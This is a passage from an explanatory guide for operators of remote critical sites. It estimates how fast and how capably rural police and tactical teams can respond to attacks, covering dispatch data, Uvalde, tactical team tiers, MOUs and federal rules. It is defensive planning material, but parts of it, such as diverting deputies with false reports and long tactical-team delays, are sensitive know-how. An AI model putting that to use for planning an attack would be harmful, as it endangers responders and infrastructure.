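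A planner can turn these densities into rough travel times. If patrol cars are at random points, the average straight-line distance from a site to the nearest car is about half the square root of the area per car. That is about 11 miles at 0.2 cars per 100 square miles, or one car per 500 square miles, and about 22 miles at 0.05. If the road is a third longer than the straight line and the deputy averages 50 miles an hour, the drive takes about 18 minutes in the first county and 36 in the second. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many cars. A site in the corner of a county is about twice as far from help as one in the middle, unless the neighboring county sends a car.

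Random placement is a crude assumption, because sheriffs put cars where most calls come from. DeKalb usually assigns one deputy to its southern zone, which is the largest of the three at 264 square miles and has the fewest people. Response times there averaged over a minute and a half longer than those farther north.

### When the deputies are busy

The nearest deputy can help only if he can leave what he is doing. Suppose a county has two deputies on shift, each busy 40% of the time, and that whether one is busy doesn't affect whether the other is. If a site needs two deputies at once, both would be free only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Exactly one would be free 48% of the time, and neither would be free 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

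Emergencies often occupy both deputies at once, so we can't assume that each is busy independently of the other. Albemarle's police chief described a "domino effect" in which a serious call takes two officers, and the department pulls them in from distant parts of the county. In the table, each deputy is always busy 40% of the time, and only the share of that time they spend on the same calls varies.

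| How the deputies' calls overlap | Both free | One free | Neither free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent calls | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Half of each deputy's busy time is on shared calls | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Every call takes both | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Sharing calls makes it more likely that both deputies are free, which helps a site that needs two, but also more likely that neither is free.

Calls also cluster in time. If each deputy is busy 70% of the time during the worst quarter of the week and 30% otherwise, the average is still 40%, but during the worst quarter both are busy 49% of the time. Elbert County, with its two deputies and a supervisor, once had two drunk drivers, a large bar fight and a domestic dispute involving a hatchet at the same time. A snowstorm causes crashes that occupy deputies and also slows the drive to the site. Attackers can pick a busy evening or occupy deputies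 with a false report from the other end of the county.

But a deputy taking a theft report can drop it for a shooting. Mourtgos and colleagues, in *Staffing Levels are the Most Important Factor Influencing Police Response Times*, analyzed seven years of records from an urban agency and found that extra officers shortened response times least for the most urgent calls, which suggests these calls already get whoever is available. A city nearly always has someone to redirect, but a rural county may not, so the planner there should count a deputy as busy only when he cannot leave what he is doing, such as when he has a prisoner in the car. The percentage of time counted this way will be lower than the one on the sheriff's workload chart.

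### Ambulance records as a larger sample

Police figures for rural emergencies come from small samples, such as Albemarle's 102 calls. Ambulance services record their times more uniformly, and researchers have compared them across the country. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a study of nearly 1.8 million patient encounters from 2015 at 485 agencies. About 4% of the encounters, or some 70,000, were in rural areas.

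| Area | Median response (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 6 | 12 |
| Suburban | 6 | 14 |
| Rural | 13 | 26 |

Nine in ten responses are faster than the 90th percentile, which was twice the median in both urban and rural areas. A planner who has only the median can therefore double it for a first guess at the 90th percentile. The National Rural Health Association's *Rural EMS* (2026) gives similar figures, with a rural average of 14 minutes and one rural patient in ten waiting 30 minutes or more.

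A newer analysis reports longer times, but they cover the whole call, including treatment at the scene and the drive to a hospital. The American College of Surgeons' *EMS Call Times in Rural Areas Take at Least 20 Minutes Longer* (2025) compares 4.8 million rural calls with 64.6 million nationally, from January 2023 to January 2025, and reports total call times of 92.8 minutes for rural calls and 74.1 minutes nationally. Parts of the announcement call these response times, but a planner who used 92.8 minutes as the time to arrival would greatly overestimate it.

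Ambulances take longer to arrive in rural areas almost everywhere. Of the 29 studies in the 2022 review *Prehospital Time Interval for Urban and Rural Emergency Medical Services* that reported a difference, 27 found significantly longer response times in rural areas. The size of the gap varies widely. In Sweden, *Geographic distribution of EMS missions and patient conditions* (2026) found that rural ambulances traveled nearly twice as far as suburban ones (23 kilometers against 12) but took only a minute longer (13 minutes against 12). Open roads can offset much of the extra distance, so distance alone is a weak predictor of response time.

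Ambulances differ from police in ways that mostly make the ambulance figures too favorable for a site waiting for deputies:

- An ambulance crew on shift exists to answer emergency calls. Deputies also serve court papers, drive prisoners and take reports.
- One ambulance is usually enough for one patient, while a site under attack needs several deputies, and the last to arrive determines when they can act.
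- Ambulance calls come from where people live and drive. A substation or a dam may be well beyond the last house.

One advantage of a patrol car is that it is already on the road and may be close, while an ambulance crew often starts from a station. Deputies on call at home lack this advantage, much like part-time firefighters. *Comparing the incomparable* (2025), another Swedish study, found that fire services took longer to set off than other responders and linked this to differences in how the services alert full-time and part-time crews.

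### False alarms and verified response

These figures apply only to calls that police treat as emergencies, and police have good reason not to treat calls from alarm companies that way. Seattle's 911 center received about 13,000 burglary alarm calls from alarm companies in 2023, and officers confirmed a crime, with an arrest or a report, in fewer than 4% of them, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*. Most of the rest came from residents or employees who tripped a sensor, and many from old or failing equipment. In 2002, the city judged more than 98% of the alarm calls that officers attended to be false, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*.

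When 4% of alarms are confirmed as crimes, police make 25 trips for each crime they find. If each round trip takes a rural deputy 40 minutes, he drives for nearly 17 hours per crime, and he may be the only deputy on duty in the county. A sheriff who gives alarms the lowest priority is using his deputies' time sensibly, even though the response to a rare real attack then waits behind minor calls such as noise complaints.

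Some departments go further and adopt verified response, sending nobody until the caller has evidence of a crime. Since October 1, 2024, Seattle police have required audio, video, an eyewitness or a panic alarm. They don't accept a motion sensor alone or an open door as evidence. In a letter published by KIRO 7, the police chief explained that the department wanted to keep enough officers available for violent incidents. Keefer (2024), in *Some Cities Are Requiring Alarm Verification for Response*, objected on behalf of the alarm industry that the city had given less than three weeks' notice and held no public hearings. This objection concerns how Seattle made the change and doesn't address the false alarm rate.

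Rural sheriffs may be more willing to come. The sheriff who described six- and eight-hour waits also said that in a rural county "you're still going to go." But response policies change, and they can differ inside and outside city limits. *Sheriff's Office Won't Respond to Certain Calls in California City* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the sheriff of Sutter County, California, posted a list of the calls that deputies would and would not answer under a proposed contract with a city. Site operators should ask whether their local agency has such a list and, if so, whether it commits officers to answering alarms.

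Cameras affect response time at a remote site because police may respond sooner to an intrusion confirmed on video. An operator who spends two minutes checking the video can report a burglary in progress with four people inside the fence, and in a place like Olympia, dispatchers send that call out immediately. Without video, the same alarm may wait until a deputy has no other calls to handle. An unattended substation has nobody to press a panic button, so its cameras have to cover the places an attacker might use, including those outside the fence, where the cameras at Metcalf were not pointed.

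### A procedure for one site

The operator needs response times measured for the site itself to show that a plan works, because county averages can only rule out a hopeless one.

1. Get the dispatch records. Ask the sheriff, or the county's dispatch center, for two or three years of calls from the patrol zone around the site. Each record should show when 911 answered, when the dispatcher assigned a unit, when the first and second units arrived, the priority and who started the call. Remove incidents that officers started themselves, and keep the emergencies. Check how many records have no arrival time.

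2. Find the 90th percentile, counting from the 911 call. If the site needs two cars, use the second arrival. A lightly populated zone may produce only a few dozen emergencies, in which case the estimate is shaky. With 29 independent records, there is a 95% chance that the slowest one is at or above the true 90th percentile, so a cautious planner with about 30 records uses the slowest.

3. Drive the routes. Time them from the places where deputies actually spend their shifts, including the far end of the county, and do it at night and in bad weather. An Albemarle county supervisor said that some roads there began as horse trails and cow paths, and no map program's estimate for a dry afternoon will show what ice does to them. Test the radio and telephone on the way. Until Elbert County changed networks, its deputies had no coverage in the far east and southeast of the county.

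4. Count the units on shift, hour by hour, from the roster. Subtract those who are usually at the jail or in court, and ask how often the others are on calls they cannot leave. Ask too how the dispatcher picks a car. The Oakland City Auditor's *Emergency Response Times Audit* (2025) recommended turning on GPS in patrol cars so that dispatchers could send the nearest one, which implies that even a large city may not have been doing so.

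5. Time the stages that the police don't record. The operator can run the first with its own alarm staff, from the sensor trip to the moment 911 answers. For the last, ask a few deputies to start at the gate and reach the positions they would take up, in the dark, using the keys and maps they would really have.

Total response time is better estimated from the whole time between 911 call and arrival in each record, plus the verification and entry times from the trials. Adding the 90th percentile of each stage gives too high a total if delays at different stages are unrelated, since few responses are slow at every stage.

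Suppose the invented site's zone had 30 emergencies in three years. The first car took an average of 17 minutes to arrive after the call, the 90th percentile was 27 minutes, and the slowest took 38. Verification adds two minutes, and waiting for the second car, entry and briefing add six. The total response time is then 25 minutes on average, 35 at the 90th percentile and 46 by the cautious figure, which uses the slowest arrival. After an alarm on the outer fence, intruders need an average of 35 minutes to finish, so the site has no margin at the 90th percentile and is 11 minutes short by the cautious figure.

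The operator should repeat the count of units whenever the sheriff's budget changes. In March 2025 the sheriff's office in King County, Washington, cut its minimum staffing because of unexpected overtime costs, and emergency response times rose in rural and suburban areas. King County (2025) announced that it had restored the deputies in July, after a council member secured $845,000 for the northern precinct. A site there that measured its response time in February would have had the wrong figure for about four months.

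## Judging whether those who arrive can stop the attack

At the invented site, deputies who take 25 minutes on average to get into position after an alarm on the outer fence have a 0.78 chance of getting there before the intruders finish. That figure comes from the EASI formula, which calculates only whether responders arrive in time. The result would be the same for two deputies with pistols as for twenty officers with an armored truck, so the planner has to estimate separately whether the people who arrive can stop the attack.

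### Why the first patrol car may not end the attack

When deputies arrive, intruders may run, surrender, fight, or keep working while some of them hold the deputies off. Copper thieves are likely to run, but a group that has planned its attack and brought rifles has probably thought about the police. Two deputies may be unable to stop such an attack even if they reach the right place before it is over.

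The table below shows each force's chance of arriving in time multiplied by its chance of winning. The assumptions are the same as before: the alarm works, the intruders need 35 minutes and every time varies by 30%. The chances of winning are invented to show the arithmetic. Each force stops two burglars 95% of the time. Against four people with rifles, two deputies win 20% of the time, six officers 50% and a full tactical team 90%.

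| Force | Response time (minutes) | Chance of arriving in time | Overall chance against two burglars | Overall chance against four people with rifles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two deputies | 25 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Six officers from several agencies | 50 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Tactical team | 90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two deputies protect the site fairly well against burglars but badly against the group armed with rifles. Even against that group, the deputies have the best overall chance of stopping the attack, despite being the weakest force, because the other forces will probably arrive too late.

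Each row covers one force responding alone. Deputies would do better than any row shows if they could pin the intruders down until the tactical team arrived, but they would have to keep the intruders from working for another 65 minutes.

### What a deputy brings

Police Magazine's *Improving SWAT Operations* (2018) reported that patrol officers commonly have access to many of the weapons that tactical teams carry, including rifles. Patrol officers usually lack ballistic helmets and shields, vests with plates that stop rifle rounds, and armored vehicles. Tactical teams are also the main users of night-vision devices and thermal cameras. The soft vest that an officer wears every day stops most handgun bullets but not rifle rounds, so a deputy may be able to shoot back at an attacker armed with a rifle but not survive a hit.

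A sheriff can close part of this gap. In Jones County, Iowa, the sheriff put a rifle, a Kevlar helmet and a tactical vest in every car, according to The Gazette's *Rural sheriff's departments struggle with low staffing levels, tightening budgets* (2018). He encouraged deputies to stop short of a dangerous scene and put the gear on, which he estimated took a minute. A planner should include that minute in the response time and ask whether the vests hold rifle plates, since "tactical vest" describes a style of vest rather than its level of protection.

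The same sheriff valued a second officer more than any of this equipment. His newest deputy usually worked nights alone, with backup at least 20 to 30 minutes away.

In the dark, whoever arrived first and has had time to look around has an advantage. The deputies lack night equipment, but the facility's operator can partly make up for this by letting the alarm operator switch on the yard lights when the deputies ask, and by having someone describe the camera picture to them over the radio as they approach.

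### Radios and site knowledge

At a remote site, deputies have to leave their cars, where their radios often work best. In Officer Magazine's *Patrolling Open Spaces* (2022), the sheriff of Branch County, Michigan, recalled that deputies on foot in some areas had no contact before the county got a new radio system and more towers. A sergeant in Adams County, Mississippi, said that a newer system there sometimes has no radio service where there is no cell service. Concrete and steel weaken signals further, so a deputy who has radio contact at the gate may lose it inside a dam's control gallery or a data hall.

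Deputies, troopers and town police may also use radio systems that don't connect with each other. Dispatchers can relay messages by voice or link two channels electronically, but relaying takes time, and linking requires someone on duty who knows how to do it, even at night. Officers who can't hear each other may mistake one another for intruders in the dark. The operator can test whether the radios connect by asking each agency to send one person with a portable radio and having them call each other from every building.

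Responders who have never seen the site also have to learn its layout under pressure. Nevada POST's *Recommended Standards for Tactical Operations and Response Teams*, from the state's police training commission, lists what patrol officers should do while they wait for a tactical team: set up a perimeter, choose a command post and a staging area, find safe routes for armored vehicles, get a floor plan, label the sides of the building and work out where a team could break in.

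An operator can do about half of that list years in advance. Large numbers on doors, a laminated plan at the gate showing routes and staging areas, and a key box that deputies can open would cost far less than another barrier. They would also save some of the six minutes allotted for entry and briefing at the hypothetical site.

### Electricity, batteries and gas

Some of the equipment at these sites can kill a responder who makes a reasonable mistake. In a high-voltage yard, current can jump through the air to a person who comes too close, and carrying a ladder or a long breaching tool makes that more likely. The ground around a fallen conductor may also be live. Responders can't tell by looking which equipment is safe, and gunfire damage makes the usual markings unreliable.

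Large batteries stay live after the building loses power. Damaged lithium-ion cells can burn, give off toxic and flammable gas, and catch fire again hours later. The older lead-acid type releases hydrogen while charging, and the hydrogen can explode if the ventilation has failed.

Many equipment rooms use gas to put out fires because water would ruin the contents. Carbon dioxide can kill within minutes at the concentration needed to flood a room. Other gases are safe enough for rooms where people work, but people should still leave when the alarm sounds. A deputy chasing someone through the building may not know that the alarm means they should leave.

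Ordinary police tools can make matters worse. Nevada POST's list of tactical skills includes chemical agents and diversionary devices, which produce a flash and a bang. Either could set off a smoke detector and release the fire-suppression gas, and a flash is dangerous in a room that contains hydrogen. In a transformer yard, police shots that miss can do as much damage as an attacker's.

The operator's control room can often cut the power to make an area safe. But if the attackers want an outage, switching off equipment to protect the deputies may give them one. The operator should decide beforehand which sections it would switch off and who can order it, so that deputies don't have to wait while a duty engineer looks for an executive to approve it. It should also give the sheriff a one-page map of areas nobody should enter without an employee's advice, and a phone number for someone who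 can give that advice at night.

### How rural tactical teams are formed

Published standards call for a tactical team when armed people are inside a building. Nevada POST defines such teams by their ability to handle incidents beyond the capacity of first responders, including barricaded gunmen and terrorism.

A rescue takes more people than most people expect. For a hostage rescue at an ordinary house, Nevada POST calls for a commander and a team leader at the command post, four people in two sniper teams, four to contain the scene, eight ready to go in at once and another eight to plan and rehearse a deliberate rescue. That makes 26 people, though Nevada POST notes that some can share roles. It also assumes that every member turns up and that the incident ends within one shift. A big industrial building has more doors to watch and more rooms to search than a house.

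The National Tactical Officers Association (NTOA), the professional body for these teams, used similar figures in its 2018 standard, as Police Magazine summarized it.

| Type of team | Commander and team leaders | Snipers | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 SWAT | 4 | 4 | 18 | 26 |
| Tier 2 SWAT | 3 | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| Tactical response team | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 |

Few rural agencies can reach the smallest of these totals. Almost half of local police agencies have fewer than ten sworn officers, according to *Contemporary Policing Issues Facing Remote, Rural Agencies*, by Gleaton, Loudy and Rzemyk. Most agencies that serve more than 50,000 people have some kind of tactical team, but Police Magazine judged that the vast majority of US agencies could not field one that met the standard. Some departments with ten officers still tried to field tactical teams, with as few as five members.

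Departments with too few officers for a tactical team usually pool them with other agencies. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, traces one of its guides for multi-agency teams to a small-town officer who asked for help because his department could spare only four or five people. The National Institute of Justice notes that compliance with the National Tactical Officers Association (NTOA) standard is voluntary, and some jurisdictions have called the standard too tough. A team's name is therefore a poor guide to its size, and one county's "SWAT team" may have 26 members while the next county's has five.

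Most tactical team members are part-time. The NTOA's 2008 guideline, quoted in *Training New Tactical Response Team Officers*, recommends a 40-hour basic course before a member's first operation and 16 hours of practice a month after that. Idaho POST's *Basic SWAT Flyer* (2026) still recommends starting with the 40-hour course. Sixteen hours a month is 192 hours a year, the same amount the Lakewood Police Department requires of its own team. A sheriff with 11 sworn officers who puts three of them on a regional team gives up 576 hours a year, more than a quarter of one officer's working time. When budgets shrink, those hours are easy to cut without outsiders noticing, so the planner should ask for attendance records.

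The NTOA has since changed its categories. The 2023 version has four tiers, and teams in the lowest only contain a scene, according to the training company Tomahawk Strategic Solutions' *New Jersey Use of Force Policy Update* (2024). Police and Security News' *NTOA Releases new Public Order and Tactical Response Operations Standards* (2024) reports another update in the summer of 2024. Since October 2024, New Jersey has let only Tier 1 and Tier 2 teams handle a barricaded person. In a state with such a legal restriction, the team nearest a site might be barred from entering the building, and the next one might be two counties away.

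### How long a team takes to arrive

These tiers describe a team's size and missions, so even a Tier 1 rating leaves open how soon the team would come. Members first have to leave whatever they are doing, which at night usually means sleeping. At the invented site, the 90 minutes might divide like this:

- 20 minutes before a supervisor decides to call the team out
- 30 minutes for members to reach the place where the team keeps its equipment
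- 10 minutes to put on gear and hear a briefing
- 30 minutes to drive to the site and get into position

The sheriff of Keweenaw County, Michigan, told Officer Magazine that backup sometimes comes from 45 to 60 miles away. At 50 miles an hour, the drive alone would take 54 to 72 minutes.

If the barriers hold for 35 minutes after the alarm and the team takes an average of 90 minutes to respond, the team is on average 55 minutes late and has a 0.03 chance of arriving in time. Calling the team out as soon as an alarm operator confirms armed intruders, four minutes after the first alarm instead of 20, cuts the average response to 74 minutes but raises the chance only to about 0.06. With the 90-minute response, the barriers would have to hold for about 160 minutes after the alarm to give the team a 0.9 chance of arriving in time.

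Hardly any fenced building can delay attackers long enough for a tactical team to arrive and stop them. A spent fuel cask or a vault deep inside a dam might. Elsewhere, the team is useful mainly after the attack, to search the site or deal with intruders trapped inside. That work is worthwhile, but a plan should not list the team as protection for the equipment.

The planner should ask for the team's records of its last ten or so unplanned call-outs, including when the request came, when enough members were in position to act, and how many members came. Planned raids don't count, because members know about them in advance. If 80% of a 19-person Tier 2 team turns up, it has about 15 people on the scene, the size of a tactical response team.

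### Uvalde: many officers, 77 minutes

Having enough officers at the scene does not ensure that they act. On May 24, 2022, a gunman with an AR-15-style rifle entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, at 11:33 a.m. and killed 19 children and two teachers. Eleven officers were inside the building within three minutes, according to the Justice Department's *Critical Incident Review* (2024). Five of them ran toward the gunfire. Shrapnel hit two officers, and all of them fell back.

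From then on, the police treated the gunman as a barricaded subject, someone they had contained and could wait out, although he was in a room with wounded children. They spent 43 minutes clearing the other classrooms, tried to negotiate, and waited for shields and a tactical team. At 12:21 he fired four more shots, and officers responded by testing keys. The first set did not work, and finding another took 15 minutes. The classroom door was probably unlocked all along, according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Justice Department's Report*. A mixed team of Border Patrol officers and deputies from two sheriffs' offices finally went in and killed the gunman at about 12:50. That was 77 minutes after the first officers entered the building, more than twice the 35 minutes intruders would need at the invented site.

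The Justice Department concluded that the officers already had enough people and equipment to go in, but they lacked someone in charge. "Overwhelming numbers" of officers came from different agencies on their own initiative, but no leader set up a command post or a staging area. School district policy made the district's police chief the commander, and he had discarded his radios on the way in. Some officers thought the gunman was already dead. The vast majority of officers from different agencies had never trained together.

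A remote site would draw on much the same mix of agencies. The Justice Department recommends that agencies in a county or region agree in writing on who will command, based partly on which has the training and staff to do it. An operator can at least ask the sheriff and the state police separately who would be in charge at the site. If their answers differ, it is unclear who would command the response, and physical barriers won't fix that.

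### The case for patrol officers

The police response at Uvalde failed by American police's own standards. Before 1999, patrol officers facing a gunman were supposed to surround the building and call a tactical team. At Columbine High School in Colorado that year, 47 minutes passed before police went in, by Garland's account. Police then adopted the rule that the first officers go straight toward the shooter, alone if necessary, and put stopping the killing ahead of their own safety. Martaindale and Blair (2019) describe how the method spread through training centers, including the Advanced Law Enforcement Rapid Response Training Center (ALERRT), founded at Texas State University in 2002.

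The record since then suggests that the first officers to arrive stop attackers more often than Uvalde would imply. The City of Madison's *2000-2024 Active Attack Data* (2025) uses FBI and ALERRT data on 597 attacks in which someone set out to kill people in a public place, mostly with a gun. In 348 cases, the attack ended before police arrived. In the other 249, police stopped the attacker about three-quarters of the time, shooting him in 132 cases and subduing him in 54. The remaining attackers killed themselves or surrendered.

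Police also usually win gunfights with these attackers. From 2020 to 2024, they exchanged fire with the shooter in 52 of 223 incidents, according to the FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States, 2024* (2025). Police killed 32 of those shooters and arrested 15, and the other five killed themselves. Officer casualties were high, averaging 0.9 killed or wounded per incident.

Riedman's *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* disputes the importance of police. He argues that the FBI leaves out attacks that fit its own definition, and of the 34 incidents it lists for 2025, he counts only five in which police killed the shooter or the shooter killed himself when they arrived. His count excludes shooters who surrendered when officers arrived, although a surrender to two deputies is a complete success for someone protecting a site.

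### What carries over to an industrial site

Deputies who have practiced moving toward gunfire without waiting for a team will be more useful anywhere than deputies who have not. The results probably also apply to a lone intruder, such as an angry former employee with a gun, and to any attack on the site's staff.

We can learn very little about a prepared group from these 597 attacks, because 582 involved one attacker, 12 involved two and three involved three. A man acting alone carried out every active shooter incident in 2025, according to Radio Big Boy's *FBI Reports 42% Rise in Active Shooter Incidents in 2025* (2026). About 68% of those incidents involved planning, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), but one man's plan to kill people differs from a four-person group's plan to get through a door and hold off the police. The FBI found that no shooter in 2024 wore body armor.

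The setting also differs. Blair, Nichols and colleagues report in *Civilian Response to Active Shooter Events* that police took an average of three minutes to reach these scenes, so a second and third car were presumably close behind. At a remote site, the first deputies may wait half an hour for backup.

They would also spend more of that time in the open. Responding officers were shot in 59 of the 597 attacks, and more than three-quarters of those officers were outdoors, often beside their cars or on the move, according to ALERRT researchers in Tactical Science's *25 Years of Data on Officers Shot During Active Shooter Events*. The researchers criticize most training for still concentrating on hallways and rooms. Officers were shot in about one attack in ten, but that rate includes attacks that had ended before police arrived. If nearly all of the 59 were among the 249 still going on, the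 rate was closer to one in four. Ambushes are deadlier. In 2025, six of the 17 officers shot in ambushes died, compared with about one in eight of all officers shot, according to the COPS Office's *2025 Blue Alert Officers Shot Year End Report*. A long straight access road across flat ground gives deputies little cover, so the site plan should show them a second way in.

The biggest difference from an active shooting is that an unstaffed site has nobody to rescue. Police accept the risk of going into a shooting alone because people are dying. When nobody is inside, the older method of containing the scene and waiting for a tactical team still applies. Nevada POST advises officers to start negotiations while the team travels, and to move in early if the suspect is about to kill or seriously injure someone. In Florida, the MSD Commission's *Response to Active Assailant Events* (2023), a draft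 model policy, has patrol officers hold the inner perimeter until the tactical team relieves them. Waiting outside was a terrible mistake at Uvalde, but a sheriff could defend it as good practice at an empty substation, since few people would want a deputy to die protecting equipment.

But containment does not protect equipment. Surrounded intruders can keep damaging it until the team arrives, and at the hypothetical site they would have finished long before then. An operator who expects deputies to go in has to ask the sheriff whether they would do so if only the intruders were inside. The answer may change if the loss would endanger people elsewhere, for instance by cutting power to a hospital, but a deputy responding at 2:00 a.m. will not know about that danger unless somebody told him beforehand.

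### A checklist for rating a force

The planner should rate each force separately, counting only what it can have in position before the intruders finish. The planner should mark each capability as shown (a record or a trial proves it), promised (someone says the force has it) or absent. High marks for some capabilities don't make up for the absence of another, since even a superb team can't get inside the fence without a key.

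| Question | What would show it |
|---|---|
| How many officers would be in position before the intruders finish, on a bad night? | Dispatch records and the night roster |
| Is that enough against the design basis threat? | A walk-through at the site with the sheriff's own supervisors |
| Does every car carry a rifle and rifle-rated armor? | A look in the trunks, and the rating on the plates |
| Can they see and work in the dark? | A night visit, with and without the yard lights |
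| Can all the agencies talk to each other, inside every building? | A radio test |
| Can they get in and find their way? | An officer who has never visited, with the key box and the plan |
| Do they know where electricity, batteries and gas could kill them? | A briefing within the past year, and a night number that someone answers |
| How big is the tactical team, and how well trained? | Membership list, tier and training attendance |
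| How soon does the team arrive, and with how many? | Times and turnout from its last ten unplanned call-outs |
| Who commands when several agencies come? | The same name from each agency, asked separately |
| Would deputies go in if no lives were at risk inside? | A plain answer from the sheriff, and a policy that matches it |

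## Writing, testing and renewing the agreement

When a planner first asks a sheriff the questions on that checklist, most of the answers are promises. The two sides usually record them in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement on what an outside force intends to do in an emergency. The operator can rarely enforce an MOU in court, but it is still worth having because writing one makes both sides settle practical matters in advance, such as which telephone line to use, and gives the operator something specific to test.

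### What published agreements contain

Private companies seldom publish their agreements with police, but some federal sites have. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) with the sheriff of Cattaraugus County, New York, covers West Valley, a nuclear cleanup site. Lockyer's *Letter of Agreement (LOA) with DuPage County Sheriff's Office* (2019) covers Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago that Lockyer then directed. The Department of Energy's *MOUs/IAs with Local Emergency Management, Law Enforcement Agencies and Medical Facilities* includes an agreement with a fire district for a spent fuel store at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado.

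All three cover how the site calls for help. West Valley telephones the sheriff's communications center and uses the radio only if the telephone system fails. Fort St. Vrain also tries the telephone first and the radio second. Fermilab's arrangement is stronger because the sheriff's dispatchers monitor a dedicated radio frequency for the laboratory around the clock. Given what happened at Metcalf, the backup should not share a cable route with the telephone. The agreement should also let the alarm operator make the call without finding a manager first.

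None of the three gives a number of responders or a response time. West Valley's sheriff agrees to a "timely and effective response", and an exhibit to the Fermilab letter lists tactical, bomb disposal and dog units. County attorneys have a reason to keep such figures out, since a firm promise could be cited in a later lawsuit. A workable compromise is a dated annex of planning estimates, such as "two deputies in position within 35 minutes of the first alarm on nine nights in ten", which states that the figures are not guarantees.

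At West Valley, deputies stay under the command of their own senior deputy or supervisor, and site security officers escort them because parts of the site are radioactive. An escort makes sense when a deputy comes to take a theft report, but it could delay him during an armed attack, and an unstaffed site has nobody to provide one. The agreement should therefore state when deputies may go in alone. At Fort St. Vrain, the fire district takes charge when it arrives. Neither document settles who commands when several police agencies respond, and unclear command was one of the failures at Uvalde.

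The West Valley agreement leaves the use of force to state and local law, which an MOU can't change. But an MOU can record whether the sheriff would send deputies into a building when only the intruders are inside, and settle how guards and deputies will recognize each other in the dark.

At least once a year, West Valley gives the sheriff's office a tour that covers the likely threats, the layout, the radiation hazards and the site's procedures. After an incident, the senior deputy gives the site the name of every officer who went in. At a power reactor, security staff search everyone who enters the protected area except police on official duty. An operator with no such rule should include a clause in the agreement saying that gate staff will not make deputies sign in when they arrive during an incident.

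Mutual aid is harder for a private operator than for a government agency because the operator has only guards to lend, not police officers. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Memorandum of Understanding for Emergency Law Enforcement Response* (2018), with the sheriff of Hidalgo County, provides for cooperation in using personnel and equipment, and both parties have police officers. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum, Protective Force Law Enforcement Authority* (2009) concerned allegations that, even at a federal site, contractor guards had exceeded their authority by giving police armed help off the site. An operator that wants to return the sheriff's favor should offer cameras, floodlights or a meeting room rather than guards. It also needs separate agreements with the state police and the next county, because the sheriff's agreement doesn't bind them.

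A sheriff's copy of an agreement is often a public record, which makes the agreement hard to keep confidential. The Department of Energy listed its agreement with the sheriff near Fort St. Vrain but withheld the text until it had chosen a contractor. An operator has less control over what a county releases, so it should leave camera blind spots and guard numbers out of the document. Deputies responding at night still need to know gate locations, routes and hazards, and withholding those would harm the site more than it would hinder an attacker.

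The most useful clause missing from all three documents is one requiring responders to tell the site when they are short of people. Either side can cancel the West Valley agreement with 30 days' written notice and the Fort St. Vrain agreement with 90, but a rural shift can lose half its deputies in one evening. If a dispatcher reports that only one deputy is available, the operator can bring in another guard or postpone maintenance that would leave a door open.

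### What US rules require of operators

Three sets of federal rules deal with police help at critical sites, but they place duties on the operator, not on the police.

| Site | Rule | What the operator must do | Written agreement required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of large radioactive sources | 10 CFR 37.45 | Describe the material and its protection to police, tell them it will request armed help, and repeat this every 12 months | No |
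| Power reactors | 10 CFR 73.55(k)(9) and Part 73, appendix C | Keep agreements current, with estimated response times and capabilities, and audit them | Yes, "to the extent practicable" |
| Critical transmission substations | CIP-014-3, requirement R5 | Include police contact and coordination information in the security plan | No |

The reactor rules are the most detailed. Under appendix C, which FindLaw reproduces, the operator's plan must list the available police agencies, their capabilities and their criteria for responding. It must also include maps showing main and alternate entry routes and where responders will gather, and set up a command structure that includes the outside police. People independent of the security department must review every part of the plan, including the police agreements, at least every 24 months. The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations,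 also requires a two-way radio or microwave voice link to the police in addition to the telephone. The link must reach both of the site's alarm stations, and the operator must identify where on the site communication could fail. An unregulated operator could copy most of this list at little cost.

The NRC's *§ 37.45 LLEA coordination* (2013), the federal model for Oregon's rule, also requires source users to coordinate with local law enforcement agencies (LLEAs) only "to the extent practicable." Users must try to obtain police help, but they don't have to succeed. They must keep records of their efforts for three years, and PolicyRisk's *NRC Clarifies What Counts as a Radioactive Materials Security Slipup* reports that the NRC's enforcement policy treats a failure to coordinate as a violation of severity level III or IV, the two lowest of four levels. But if a sheriff never answers, a hospital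 only has to keep asking and notify the regulator, as under Oregon's version.

CIP-014 does not use the phrase and requires less. As quoted in training slides from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability standards in much of Texas, the standard calls only for "law enforcement contact and coordination information". A current telephone number and a paragraph on who calls it might be enough to comply. Texas RE's *Physical Security* also recommends coordinating the response with local police and exercising the plan periodically, but as good practice rather than as requirements.

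Source users may soon have to coordinate with police less often. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposes contact every three years instead of every 12 months. The agency reasons that once the police know the layout and both sides have documented what to expect, annual contact is unnecessary unless conditions change. Users would still have to contact police earlier if a change at the site made the material more vulnerable, but not if the sheriff's office changed, although much of the uncertainty comes from that office. Most sheriffs serve four-year terms, so one who took office a month after the last contact could serve nearly three years before hearing from the hospital.

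The saving is small. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Beefs Up Rules to Shield Radioactive Materials Better*, the NRC estimates that coordination now costs each of some 960 license holders about $176 a year. It puts the total saving at $1.18 million over ten years, which works out to about $123 per license holder per year. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research center, supports much of the proposal. But in a summary that Marlin (2026) reposted on an industry forum, it objects that the rule treats coordination as something two parties do periodically, when a real incident would involve many more responders and require radiological expertise that local police lack. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the NRC's rulemaking, lists March 31, 2027 as the date for the final rule.

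### Why an agreement binds so little

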